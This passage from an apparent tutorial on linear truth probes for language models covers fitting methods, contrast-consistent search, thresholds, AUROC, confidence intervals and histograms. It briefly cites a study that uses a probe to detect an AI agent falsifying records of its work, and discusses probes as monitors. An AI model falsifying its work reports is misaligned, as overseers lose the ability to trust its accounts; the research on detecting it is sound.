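| (1, −0.706) | 0.035 | 0.122 | 65.4 | 99.997% |
| (1, −0.75) | 0 | 0.125 | 64.0 | 99.997% |

The corrected vector doesn't quite reach (1, −0.75), because removing the last of the interference would add more error from noise than it would eliminate. With more noise, the best vector would be closer to (1, 0).

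The correction also helps when the data are unbalanced. In the version with 80% and 20% of statements on topic, the readout vector is about (1, −0.62), and the topic changes the score by only 0.10. Some interference remains because the topic is real evidence about truth in that dataset.

Σ describes how other properties vary in one dataset, and they may vary differently in others. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the correction only when they test a probe on further statements from its training dataset. On other datasets, they use the plain difference in means.

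### Logistic regression

The most common method fits w and a constant b so that the probe assigns high probabilities to the correct labels. It turns each score into a probability with the *sigmoid* function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0:

p(x) = σ(w·h(x) + b)

It then minimises the *cross-entropy* loss over the training statements:

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))]

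(Here Σᵢ is a sum over statements, not the covariance matrix.) A true statement with p = 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, and one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6. Each step of gradient descent, the usual way to reduce the loss, changes w in proportion to the sum of (yᵢ − p(xᵢ))h(xᵢ), so statements that the probe already classifies correctly and confidently have almost no effect on w, while those near the boundary or on the wrong side have a large one. Difference in means gives every statement in a class the same weight.

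*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression can separate classes better when the line between their means isn't the best direction. The *linear support vector machine* is similar, but it replaces cross-entropy with a loss that is zero for any example far enough on the correct side of the boundary. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses all three methods to separate rhetorical questions from ones that ask for information.

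Logistic regression and the corrected difference in means agree under one set of assumptions. Suppose that the true and false activations follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ. In the logarithm of the odds that an activation belongs to a true statement, the quadratic terms of the two distributions cancel, which leaves

log odds = (Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻))·h + constant

Logistic regression fits a linear function to these log odds, so with unlimited data it finds the same vector. Marks and Tegmark present the corrected difference in means as a way to get a good decision boundary while still keeping track of the uncorrected difference.

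On real data, logistic regression and difference in means can differ in accuracy. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On held-out questions from the same set, logistic regression was correct 82.3% of the time and difference in means 77.1%. Marks and Tegmark averaged over several datasets of statements and found little difference between the methods for LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, though difference in means did worse for the 7B model.

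### Why a good classifier can point away from the property

Logistic regression tilts away from the representation vector most clearly in the two-property example without noise. The activations occupy only four points, and true and false statements are linearly separable. The gap between the false and true scores is 0.4 with (1, 0) and 1 with (1, −0.75). Dividing by the length of each vector gives the gap in activation space, which is 0.4 for (1, 0) and 1/1.25 = 0.8 for (1, −0.75), the widest gap possible in any direction.

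Marks and Tegmark, citing a result by Soudry and colleagues, explain that logistic regression on separable data converges to the direction with the widest gap between the two classes. In the example, it would converge to (1, −0.75), even though the network adds (1, 0) to represent truth. The direction tilts because the two representation vectors are not perpendicular. If they were, both methods would return (1, 0).

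The tilt is correct for classification because it removes a source of error, but it is misleading if someone treats w as the direction in which the network stores truth. In the example, changing a statement from false to true leaves the second number in h unchanged. The corrected vector still gives that number a weight of −0.71 because it indicates the topic, which the readout uses to subtract the topic's contribution from the first number. A researcher who inspected the weights might wrongly conclude that the second number carries information about truth.

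Adding the corrected readout vector, (1, −0.706), to an activation to make a false statement "true" would also change the topic from present to almost absent, because the vector's dot product with the topic's readout vector, (0, 1.25), is −0.88. Adding (1, 0) would not change the topic. If Σ is known, one can compute either vector from the other, up to scale, because Σw is proportional to μ⁺ − μ⁻.

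Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that researchers who report a probe's accuracy treat its weight vector w as a readout vector, while those who add w to activations treat it as a displacement. Mehrafarin and Konstas wanted a direction that would change a model's answers, so they built it from class means rather than from their probes' weights, which did not point along the difference between the classes.

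*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models resolve conflicts between instructions, shows the correction's effect on real activations. It plots each activation's score against its position along the main direction of the remaining variation. With difference in means, the points form a tilted cloud, so the score still varies with something other than the property. The tilt disappears with the corrected vector and with logistic regression. Finding out whether the uncorrected direction has more influence on a model's output requires experiments that change the activations.

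### Contrast-consistent search

All the methods so far need people to label statements as true or false, so they are of limited use for finding out what a model has learned about questions that people answer wrongly or can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search*, which uses only the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

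They start from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and complete each one in two ways, with "Yes" (x⁺) and with "No" (x⁻). One of the two is correct, but the method isn't told which. The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and the average "No" activation from all the "No" ones. They then fit a probe p(x) = σ(w·h(x) + b) to minimise the average over all pairs of

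[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the *consistency* loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term, the *confidence* loss, is small only when one of the two is close to 0. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. To answer a question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and an average above 0.5 counts as "Yes".

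The loss does not determine the sign of w, because a probe that gave every correct answer a probability of 0 and every incorrect one a probability of 1 would also have zero loss. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever of the two interpretations gave the higher accuracy. This requires labels, but only to make one choice for a whole test set.

Across five models and ten datasets, which included movie reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, contrast-consistent search was correct 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were correct 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Contrast-consistent search does much better on simple statements. Schouten and Bloem measured an average accuracy of 99% on *cities* in Llama-2-7B, using 30 random starting values for w.

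### What the search may find instead of truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the consistency condition of Burns and colleagues, who had argued that few properties other than truth would. Let g(q) be 1 for any subset of the questions and 0 for the rest. A probe with p(x⁺) = g(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − g(q) answers each question with g(q). Its consistency loss is zero because the two probabilities add up to 1, and its confidence loss is zero because one of them is 0.

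The proof does not show whether a linear probe can compute such a function from a model's activations, or whether the fitting procedure would find it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave the language model Chinchilla-70B pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contained the same movie review, followed by a claim that it was "positive" in one and "negative" in the other. They then chose "Banana" or "Shed" at random for each pair and added it to the end of both texts. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated the reviews perfectly by the added word.

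Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them equal probabilities and have a high consistency loss. A probe with low loss has to respond to the combination of the label and the final word, for instance with a high probability for "positive" with "Shed" and for "negative" with "Banana". Subtracting the averages removes the effect of the label on its own, but not of the combination. Truth also depends on a combination in this task, since "positive" is true of a favourable review and "negative" of an unfavourable one. Both patterns give a low loss, so which one the probe finds depends on which is more prominent in the activations.

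In a more realistic version, the text said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the actual sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the final word. Logistic regression with correct labels still worked well in their experiments, so a linear probe could still find the information about the reviews.

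Later work by Schouten and Bloem helps explain why prominence matters so much. They fitted probes with each of the two loss terms alone. On *cities*, the confidence loss gave 98% accuracy and the consistency loss gave 70%. Preventing the trivial solution by other means did not make up for the missing confidence loss. They found that the confidence loss pulls w towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, because large scores produce confident probabilities. The probe is therefore more likely to find a property that causes a lot of variation, whether or not that property is truth.

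They replaced the loss with a problem that has an exact solution. Among all vectors w of length 1, it selects the one that minimises the sum over pairs of

(w·h(x⁺)) × (w·h(x⁻))

This quantity is most negative when the two scores in each pair are large and have opposite signs. The solution doesn't depend on random starting values, and the calculation returns further directions ranked by how well they satisfy the criterion. On COPA, a set of questions about the likely cause or effect of an event, the first direction did no better than guessing. The texts with the most extreme scores showed that it tracked whether the event was pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction identified the correct answers 70% of the time, but choosing it over the first required labels or a person's judgement.

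*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes another fix, which is to group similar activations and normalise each group separately before the search. If the groups correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", this removes the distracting pattern, but the next most prominent property may not be truth either.

### Bias and regularisation

Two studies that both report "logistic regression" may have fitted quite different vectors. One reason is that some studies include a constant b, or *bias*, and others don't. Marks and Tegmark, and Poulis and colleagues, subtract the mean and leave out the bias because they want a direction through the origin. Mehrafarin and Konstas include a bias. Leaving out both the bias and the subtraction can greatly reduce accuracy. In the two-property example, nearly all true statements score above zero along (1, 0), but so do the false on-topic ones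 and half of the false off-topic ones, so accuracy falls to 62.5%. No vector could exceed 87.5%, because the false off-topic statements are centred on the origin and any boundary through the origin cuts them in half.

*Regularisation* adds a penalty for long vectors, usually a multiple of w·w. Without a penalty, logistic regression has no best solution on separable data, because making w longer always raises the probabilities of the correct labels. The penalty stops this growth, but it also changes the direction of w. Under a very strong penalty, w is so short that every probability is close to 0.5. All statements then influence w nearly equally and, if the classes are balanced, w points along the difference in means. Weakening the penalty lets w turn away from overlapping properties. Stopping the fit early can have a similar effect, since the first step of plain gradient descent from w =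 0 is also along the difference in means. Poulis and colleagues use both methods, setting the penalty to 0.1 and stopping after 1,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent.

The covariance correction also needs regularisation, because Σ may have no inverse. With 1,116 training statements in 4,096 dimensions, the activations don't vary within the classes in some directions, so Σ can't be inverted. A common remedy is to add a small number λ to each diagonal entry of Σ. In the two-property example, λ = 0.1 changes the corrected vector from (1, −0.71) to (1, −0.44), and λ = 1 changes it to (1, −0.10). A low cosine between two studies' vectors may therefore reflect different regularisation settings rather than a difference between the models.

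### Choosing the layer and token

The choice of activation can matter as much as the fitting method. Marks and Tegmark chose theirs by *activation patching*, copying activations from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt. Of the activations at the end of the statement that affected the model's answer, they took the one from the latest layer, which was layer 15 at the full stop in LLaMA-2-13B. This criterion has the advantage of selecting activations the model uses. But in the patching experiment the model was given labelled examples and had to produce a verdict, while the activations for the probes came from statements on their own, so the best layer might not be the same.

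Bürger and colleagues, among others, chose the layer with the highest ratio of *between-class* to *within-class* variance. Between-class variance is the spread of the two class means around the overall mean, and within-class variance is the spread of the statements around their own class mean. The ratio requires no probe and is quick to compute at every layer. Poulis and colleagues calculated it for nine kinds of statement and found that it peaked at different layers for different kinds, which is one reason they fitted probes at every layer.

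This ratio can also underestimate how well the classes can be separated at a layer. In the two-property example, the variance summed over both dimensions is 0.25 between classes and 0.27 within them, so the ratio is 0.93, although a linear probe can separate the classes almost perfectly. The ratio includes all the variation due to topic, which a suitable readout vector can cancel. The best layer may therefore depend on the fitting method. *How Language Models Choose Sides* shows its Llama-3.1-8B results at layer 14 for difference in means, layer 20 for logistic regression and layer 26 for the corrected difference.

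The effect of the choice of token also depends on the method. Schouten and Bloem tested a variant of contrast-consistent search that takes the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. On *cities*, this direction classified 99% of statements correctly at the token before the full stop but only 51% at the full stop. The direction with the second-most variation reached 97% at the full stop, so the activations there did contain the information, but the variant had found a more prominent feature instead.

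The most direct way to choose a location is to fit a probe at every candidate and compare the probes' accuracies on a separate *validation* set. Liu and colleagues did this for the 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention layers) of LLaMA-2-7B-chat. They kept the best one or two heads for each of their validation sets and trained a final probe on the combined outputs of the selected heads. With so many candidates, some will do well on the validation statements by luck, so the final probe's accuracy must be measured on a third set of statements not used for fitting or selection.

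## Thresholds, accuracy and ranking scores

A probe predicts "true" when a statement's score w·h(x) exceeds the threshold τ. Accuracy therefore depends on both how well w ranks true statements above false ones and where τ is set. A probe can rank statements almost perfectly and still mislabel half of them if τ is badly placed.

### Choosing the threshold

Logistic regression has a built-in threshold, because its predicted probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when w·h(x) + b > 0. Other methods need a separate rule for setting one, and these rules differ in which information from the probe's test data they use.

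| Rule for τ | How it works | What it borrows from the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, centred on training data | Subtract the mean training activation and cut at zero | Nothing |
| Zero, centred on test data | Subtract the mean test activation and cut at zero | The average test activation |
| Midpoint | Cut halfway between the mean scores of true and false training statements | Nothing |
| Best validation cut | Try many cuts on separate labelled statements | Nothing, though the statements usually come from the same source |
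| Half labelled true | Cut at the median test score | All the test scores, and the fact that half the statements are true |
| Fixed false-alarm rate | Cut where, say, 2% of known negatives score higher | Nothing, if the negatives are separate |
| Best test cut | Try many cuts on the test statements | Every label |

Marks and Tegmark use a threshold of zero for their probes. For the model's own TRUE or FALSE answers, which they compare with the probes, they instead choose the threshold that labels half of the statements true. This improves the model's accuracy by a few percentage points.

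Threshold rules that assume a balanced test set work well on datasets like *cities*, where exactly half of the statements are true, but they can fail on unbalanced ones. In the two-property example, the readout vector (1, −0.75) gives scores of about 0 to false statements and 1 to true ones, with a standard deviation of 0.125. If half of the test statements are true, the mean score is 0.5, which is a good threshold. If only 10% are true, the mean is 0.1, and 21% of the false statements score above it. Labelling half of the statements true would be worse, because at least 40% of the whole set would be false statements labelled true. The midpoint between the mean scores of the two training classes would stay at 0.5 and cause almost no errors.

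Setting τ on validation data requires more labels. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations reveal that a text breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. They used 40% of their labelled pairs to compute the readout vector, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set the threshold and the last 20% for a single test.

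Accuracy at the threshold that works best on the test data shows what a probe could achieve if the correct answers were already known. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, call this figure an optimistic ceiling and report it alongside accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5. For Llama-3-8B, the ceiling was 76.5% and the accuracy at 0.5 was 74%. Comparisons between methods are fair only if all of them use the same kind of threshold. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses 0.5 for its probes and an optimised threshold for the rival methods. This favours the rival methods, so it doesn't explain why the probes did better.

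### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

*Accuracy* is the share of statements that the probe labels correctly. If 90 of 100 statements are false, a rule that labels all of them "false" is 90% accurate without using their content.

Measuring the two kinds of error separately exposes such a rule. The *true-positive rate*, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of true statements that the probe labels true. The *false-positive rate* is the share of false statements that it labels true. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the probe's accuracy on true statements and its accuracy on false ones. *Precision* is the share of statements labelled true that really are true.

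Suppose a probe labels 8 of the 10 true statements and 9 of the 90 false ones as true.

| Measure | Always "false" | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | (8 + 81)/100 = 89% |
| True-positive rate | 0% | 8/10 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 9/90 = 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | (80% + 90%)/2 = 85% |
| Precision | undefined | 8/17 = 47% |

The probe is slightly less accurate than giving the same answer for every statement, but it is far more informative. When exactly half of the statements are true, accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same.

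Precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of items that are positive. A probe that detects 95% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives has a precision of 95% on a balanced test set. Among 10,000 items of which 1% are positive, the same probe flags 95 of the 100 positives and 495 of the 9,900 negatives, so its precision is 95/590, or about 16%. A balanced test can therefore overstate how well a probe would monitor for something rare.

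Some studies also report *F1*, which combines precision (P) and the true-positive rate (R) into one number, 2PR/(P + R). The probe in the table has an F1 of 0.59. Like accuracy, F1 depends on the threshold. Sadhu and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, a model trained to flag unsafe text, on their compliance task. Its F1 was 0.158 with its built-in threshold and 0.804 after they reset the threshold using ten labelled pairs.

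Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed positives. The size of this trade-off depends on how much the two groups of scores overlap. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes two types of false answer. For the type whose activations closely resemble those of correct answers, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the true-positive rate from 0.697 to 0.433 and the false-positive rate from 0.417 to 0.229. Balanced accuracy was 64% at 0.1 and 60% at 0.9, so no threshold in that range would have made the detector good. For the other type, the true-positive rate stayed above 0.83 over the whole range, and the false-positive rate was below 0.04 at the highest threshold.

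### Measuring the order of the scores

The *AUROC* does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as one half. For example, suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

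AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. In the example, the curve rises to 2/3 as the threshold passes the scores 0.9 and 0.6. It then moves right by 1/2 at 0.5, rises to 1 at 0.4, and moves right by another 1/2 at 0.2. The area under it is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 5/6.

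An AUROC of 1 means every true test statement scores higher than every false one, so w separates the two classes on that test set. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a value near 0 means the order is reversed, as can happen with negated statements. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change the AUROC. Changing the base rate doesn't systematically change it either, as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution.

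But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee good performance at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) replays records of an AI agent's work through the model GLM-4.7-Flash and uses a linear probe to detect falsification. The probe's AUROC is 0.979. It detects 56.8% of the records with falsification when the threshold allows false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit is 1%. The highest-scoring neutral turns hardly affect the AUROC, which averages over all pairs, but they determine how high a strict threshold has to be.

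A probe can also have a good AUROC but an accuracy that looks worthless. Suppose false statements score 0 on average and true ones 1, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5. The AUROC is then 0.92. If only 1% of the statements are true, the most accurate threshold is about 1.65, well above the average score of true statements. That threshold gives an accuracy of 99.05%, barely more than the 99% from always answering "false". The probe could still be useful for choosing which statements a person should check first.

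### When the order survives and the threshold fails

A change in the test statements can make a threshold inaccurate without affecting the order of the scores. In the two-property example, the readout vector (1, 0) with τ = 0.8 had an accuracy of 98.9%. If every test statement instead has the topic at strength 2, and half of the statements are true, the topic adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to every score. False statements then score about 1.2 and true ones about 2.2. All of these scores are above 0.8, so the probe labels every statement true. Its accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is almost exactly 1, because the gap of 1 between the groups is ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

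Whether truth is "linearly readable" here depends on whether the phrase allows a new readout or requires the old probe to work. Setting rare extreme noise aside, truth is linearly separable among the new statements, since (1, 0) with τ = 1.7 classifies them correctly. It is also ε-linearly represented among them, because subtracting 1.2 from each score brings it close to 0 or 1. With the original constant, the same vector misses the correct values by 1.2. The old probe, with its fixed w and τ, fails, but the definitions require only that some readout vector and constant exist.

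The answer for (1, 0) changes again if the inputs include both the old and the new statements, because false statements with a strong topic score higher than true off-topic ones. If topic strengths of 0, 1 and 2 are equally common, the AUROC of (1, 0) is about 0.90, compared with nearly 1 on each set separately. Truth is still linearly readable over the combined set under both definitions, but only with a vector that cancels the topic, such as (1, −0.75).

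Centring on the new statements would have restored the accuracy of (1, 0), because their mean score is 1.7. Labelling the higher-scoring half true would also have worked. Both methods use the test data and rely on the new statements being balanced between true and false. A few new labels can also be enough to correct the threshold. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) uses probes on video-language models to predict whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. In seven tests where the base rate had changed to between 13% and 29%, the old threshold was on average 23 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one. Refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos, without changing the readout vector, closed 92.7% of this gap. But even the best threshold was at most 2.8 percentage points more accurate than always answering "not ready". The probes' AUROC was between 0.65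 and 0.76, so the order of the scores still carried some information that accuracy could not measure at these base rates.

Truth probes have the same problem. Mishra and colleagues took medical exam questions, paired each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles. They trained probes on the textbook style and tested them on all four.

| Style (Llama-3-8B) | AUROC | Best cut | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at best cut |
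|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.808 | 0.64 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Patient | 0.730 | 0.97 | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.681 | 1.00 | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.04 | 63.0% | 68.0% |

They conclude that the ranking survives a change of style and the scale of the scores does not, but for this model most of the lost accuracy comes from worse ranking. Even with the best threshold for each style, accuracy is about 10 percentage points lower on average in the other three styles than in the textbook style. Refitting the threshold gains only 3 to 5.5 points in those styles. The best threshold does vary greatly between styles, though some of this variation may be noise, since each threshold comes from only 200 test items.

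The unstable cuts also mean that a probe's output can't be treated as a probability. Mishra and colleagues grouped the outputs into ten ranges and compared the average output in each range with the share of answers that were correct. The average difference, called the *expected calibration error*, was 0.341. *Platt scaling*, which fits a new sigmoid to the scores using labelled examples, reduced it to 0.135, still well above 0.05, the conventional limit for good calibration. Platt scaling normally keeps the scores in the same order, so it can correct the threshold but not the AUROC.

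### How high a score has to be

Researchers have not agreed on what score counts as success. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* calls an AUROC above 0.95 near-perfect, one below 0.75 weak, and one of about 0.55 an almost complete failure. But *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) reports "significant" transfer for AUROCs as low as 0.57. The researchers trained small nonlinear probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two other question sets.

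| Study | Score | How the study describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Over 95% accuracy on a new topic | Generally high generalisation |
| Poulis and colleagues | AUROC of 0.96 on other tasks | Very good generalisation |
| Poulis and colleagues | AUROC of 0.57 on a harder task | Failure to generalise |
| Bhandari and colleagues | AUROC of 0.57 to 0.74 on other datasets | Significant transfer |
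| *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* | Accuracy of at least 80% | Linearly decodable |
| Mishra and colleagues | AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 | Not sufficient for monitoring answers to patients |

The two verdicts on 0.57 differ because Poulis and colleagues compare it with the 0.82 achieved by a probe trained on the harder task itself, while Bhandari and colleagues test whether it could be due to chance. They shuffled the labels 1,000 times, and no shuffled AUROC reached the observed one. Their test sets have between 1,200 and 6,200 items. With 6,200 items, half of them positive, the AUROC under random labels has a standard deviation of only about 0.007, so 0.57 is clearly above chance. With 200 items the standard deviation would be about 0.04, and the same score would be weak evidence. Because significance depends so much on the number of items,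 it is a poor measure of how well the probe works.

Accuracy and AUROC are also on different scales. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread, and δ is the distance between their means in standard deviations, then

AUROC = Φ(δ/√2) and the best balanced accuracy = Φ(δ/2)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.57 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 55% on balanced data, 0.80 to 72%, 0.95 to 88% and 0.99 to 95%. Marks and Tegmark's result of over 95% accuracy is thus considerably stronger than an AUROC of 0.95.

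The pass mark depends on the claim. Linear separability requires an AUROC of exactly 1 for some readout vector. A finite test can't establish this for every possible input, and one misordered pair rules it out only for the vector tested. If the claim allows some error, the pass mark is the amount allowed, which researchers should set before they see the results. A monitor should be judged by its detection rate at a false-alarm rate its users can accept. A claim about what the network has computed also needs a comparison with simpler explanations, because a raw score has no fixed meaning, as *How High Is 0.6?* argues.

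### What a few hundred statements can establish

Many of these figures come from small test sets. Poulis and colleagues tested their probes on 300 to 600 statements per task, and Mishra and colleagues tested each writing style on 200 items. If the items are independent, an approximate 95% confidence interval for an accuracy p measured on n items is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 74% on 200 items, this gives a range of 68% to 80%. Halving its width would take four times as many items.

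Items in truth datasets often come in pairs, so they aren't independent. Mishra and colleagues use 200 items that cover only 100 facts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. They therefore use a *bootstrap* that resamples facts. It draws 100 facts at random, allowing repeats, keeps both answers for each fact, and recomputes the AUROC. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The AUROC was 0.802 for Llama-3-8B, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.86, and 0.768 for Gemma-3-4B, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.83. The intervals overlap, so we can't tell from them which model has the better probe or whether the two are equal. Bootstrapping the difference between the models on the same facts would compare them more directly.

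The method fails on very small sets. For eight items about rare diseases, the interval for Gemma-2-2B ran from 0.44 to 1. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC on eight such items was 1, and both ends of the interval were also 1 because resampling a perfectly ordered set always gives another perfectly ordered set. Mishra and colleagues warn that these intervals are unreliable.

Instead of reporting a perfect score, Sadhu and colleagues give a *Clopper–Pearson* bound. For accuracy, this is the lowest true accuracy that would produce a perfect result at least 5% of the time. If all n independent items are correct, the bound is 0.05^(1/n), which is 69% for eight items and 98.5% for 200.

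None of these intervals accounts for a change of dataset. When Mishra and colleagues applied the Llama-3-8B probe to questions from a different medical exam, its AUROC fell by 0.20, to far below the lower end of its interval.

Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer for each writing style using the test statements, and the intervals don't correct for that either. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* estimates how much such a choice can inflate a score by randomly swapping the true and false labels within 45 pairs of statements, repeating the whole analysis, and taking the best of 29 layers each time. With these meaningless labels, the best layer's AUROC averages 0.588 and exceeds 0.664 in 5% of the repetitions. The AUROC with the real labels was 0.938, so the choice of layer can't account for it, but a best-layer score of 0.65 on so few pairs would be weak evidence of any signal.

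## Histograms of projections and what they show

Accuracy and AUROC each reduce hundreds of scores to one number, and very different sets of scores can produce the same number. A histogram shows the whole distribution, so it can reveal why a readout fails or how much room for error it has.

### Drawing and reading the plot

To draw the plot, a researcher computes the score w·h(x) for every held-out statement. They divide the range of scores into equal-width bins, count the true and false statements in each bin, and draw the two sets of counts in different colours on the same axis. A vertical line marks the threshold τ.

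The table below does this numerically for the two-property example, with 100 statements of each of the four kinds (true or false, on or off topic). Each row is a bin 0.2 wide, and the counts are rounded expected values.

| Centre of bin | False, w = (1, 0) | True, w = (1, 0) | False, w = (1, −0.75) | True, w = (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 16 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| 0.0 | 68 | 0 | 115 | 0 |
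| 0.2 | 16 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 68 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 41 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 68 | 0 | 115 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 41 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

With the readout vector (1, 0), the false statements have peaks at 0 and 0.6 and the true ones at 1 and 1.6. Two peaks within one class suggest that something other than truth affects the score. The distance between them, 0.6, is the interference from the topic. Colouring the histogram by topic instead of truth would confirm this, because the peaks at 0.6 and 1.6 would share a colour. With (1, −0.75), which cancels the topic, each class has a single peak.

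The choice of bins can mislead. The bin centred on 0.8 makes the overlap look substantial because it holds 16 statements of each class, although the threshold τ = 0.8 cuts the bin in half and leaves only about two of each on the wrong side. Bins 1.0 wide with an edge at 0.8 would merge the four peaks into two blocks and hide the topic. Very narrow bins can show peaks that are only noise. Poulis and colleagues had 478 test statements for *cities*, or 239 per class, which is about 12 per bin over 20 bins. Chance typically changes such a count by three or four, so a small dip between two bars is not a reliable sign of two peaks.

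Some researchers instead draw a smooth *density plot*, made by placing a small bump at each score and adding up the bumps. Each bump spreads to both sides of its score, so the two curves can overlap even when every true statement scores higher than every false one.

If both groups shift together, the gap between them stays the same, but the threshold τ is then in the wrong place. This happened when a strong topic added 1.2 to every score. Drawing a separate histogram for each dataset keeps such shifts from looking like overlap between the groups.

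A long tail on one side, or *skew*, can appear when some other property changes the size of the scores. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found that, on a set of scientific facts, the squared score fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tokens, so a statement four times as long would score about half as far from zero. In a dataset of mixed lengths, the long statements would cluster near zero and the short ones would form the outer tails. Bürger and colleagues warn that this estimate comes from one narrow dataset with noisy results.

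### From the picture to accuracy and AUROC

Because the length of w is arbitrary, what matters is the gap between the two groups relative to their spread:

D = (mean true score − mean false score) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores within each class. If the two classes have different spreads, a common choice for s is the square root of the average of their variances. D is the distance called δ in the earlier formulas for accuracy and AUROC, and D² is Fisher's ratio.

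Those formulas follow from treating the true and false scores as two bell curves of equal width. A threshold halfway between the means is D/2 standard deviations from each, so the share of statements on the correct side is Φ(D/2). The AUROC is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. The difference between their scores averages D standard deviations, and its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single score because the variances add. The difference is therefore positive with probability Φ(D/√2).

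| D | Area shared by the two curves | Best accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 32% | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 13% | 93% | 98% |
| 4 | 5% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 0.006% | 99.997% | almost 100% |

If half of the statements are true, the best accuracy is one minus half of the shared area, so readers can estimate accuracy by eye. They need the true and false statements to be in different colours, because without colours two equal groups form two visible peaks only when D exceeds 2. At D = 2 the combined histogram is a single hump with a flat top, although a threshold would still label 84% of the statements correctly.

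The formulas can be wrong for other shapes. The readout vector (1, 0) has D = 3.16, which would imply an accuracy of 94.3%, but its actual accuracy is 98.9%. Most of the spread within each class comes from the distance between its two narrow peaks, and few examples cross the threshold.

### Separability and small error

Linear separability requires only that the colours for true and false statements don't overlap in the histogram. Suppose false statements score from 0 to 0.49 and true ones from 0.51 to 1, with both spread evenly. The histogram is then an almost unbroken flat block that changes colour in the middle. The readout classifies every statement correctly, but some of its scores are 0.49 away from the correct value of 0 or 1.

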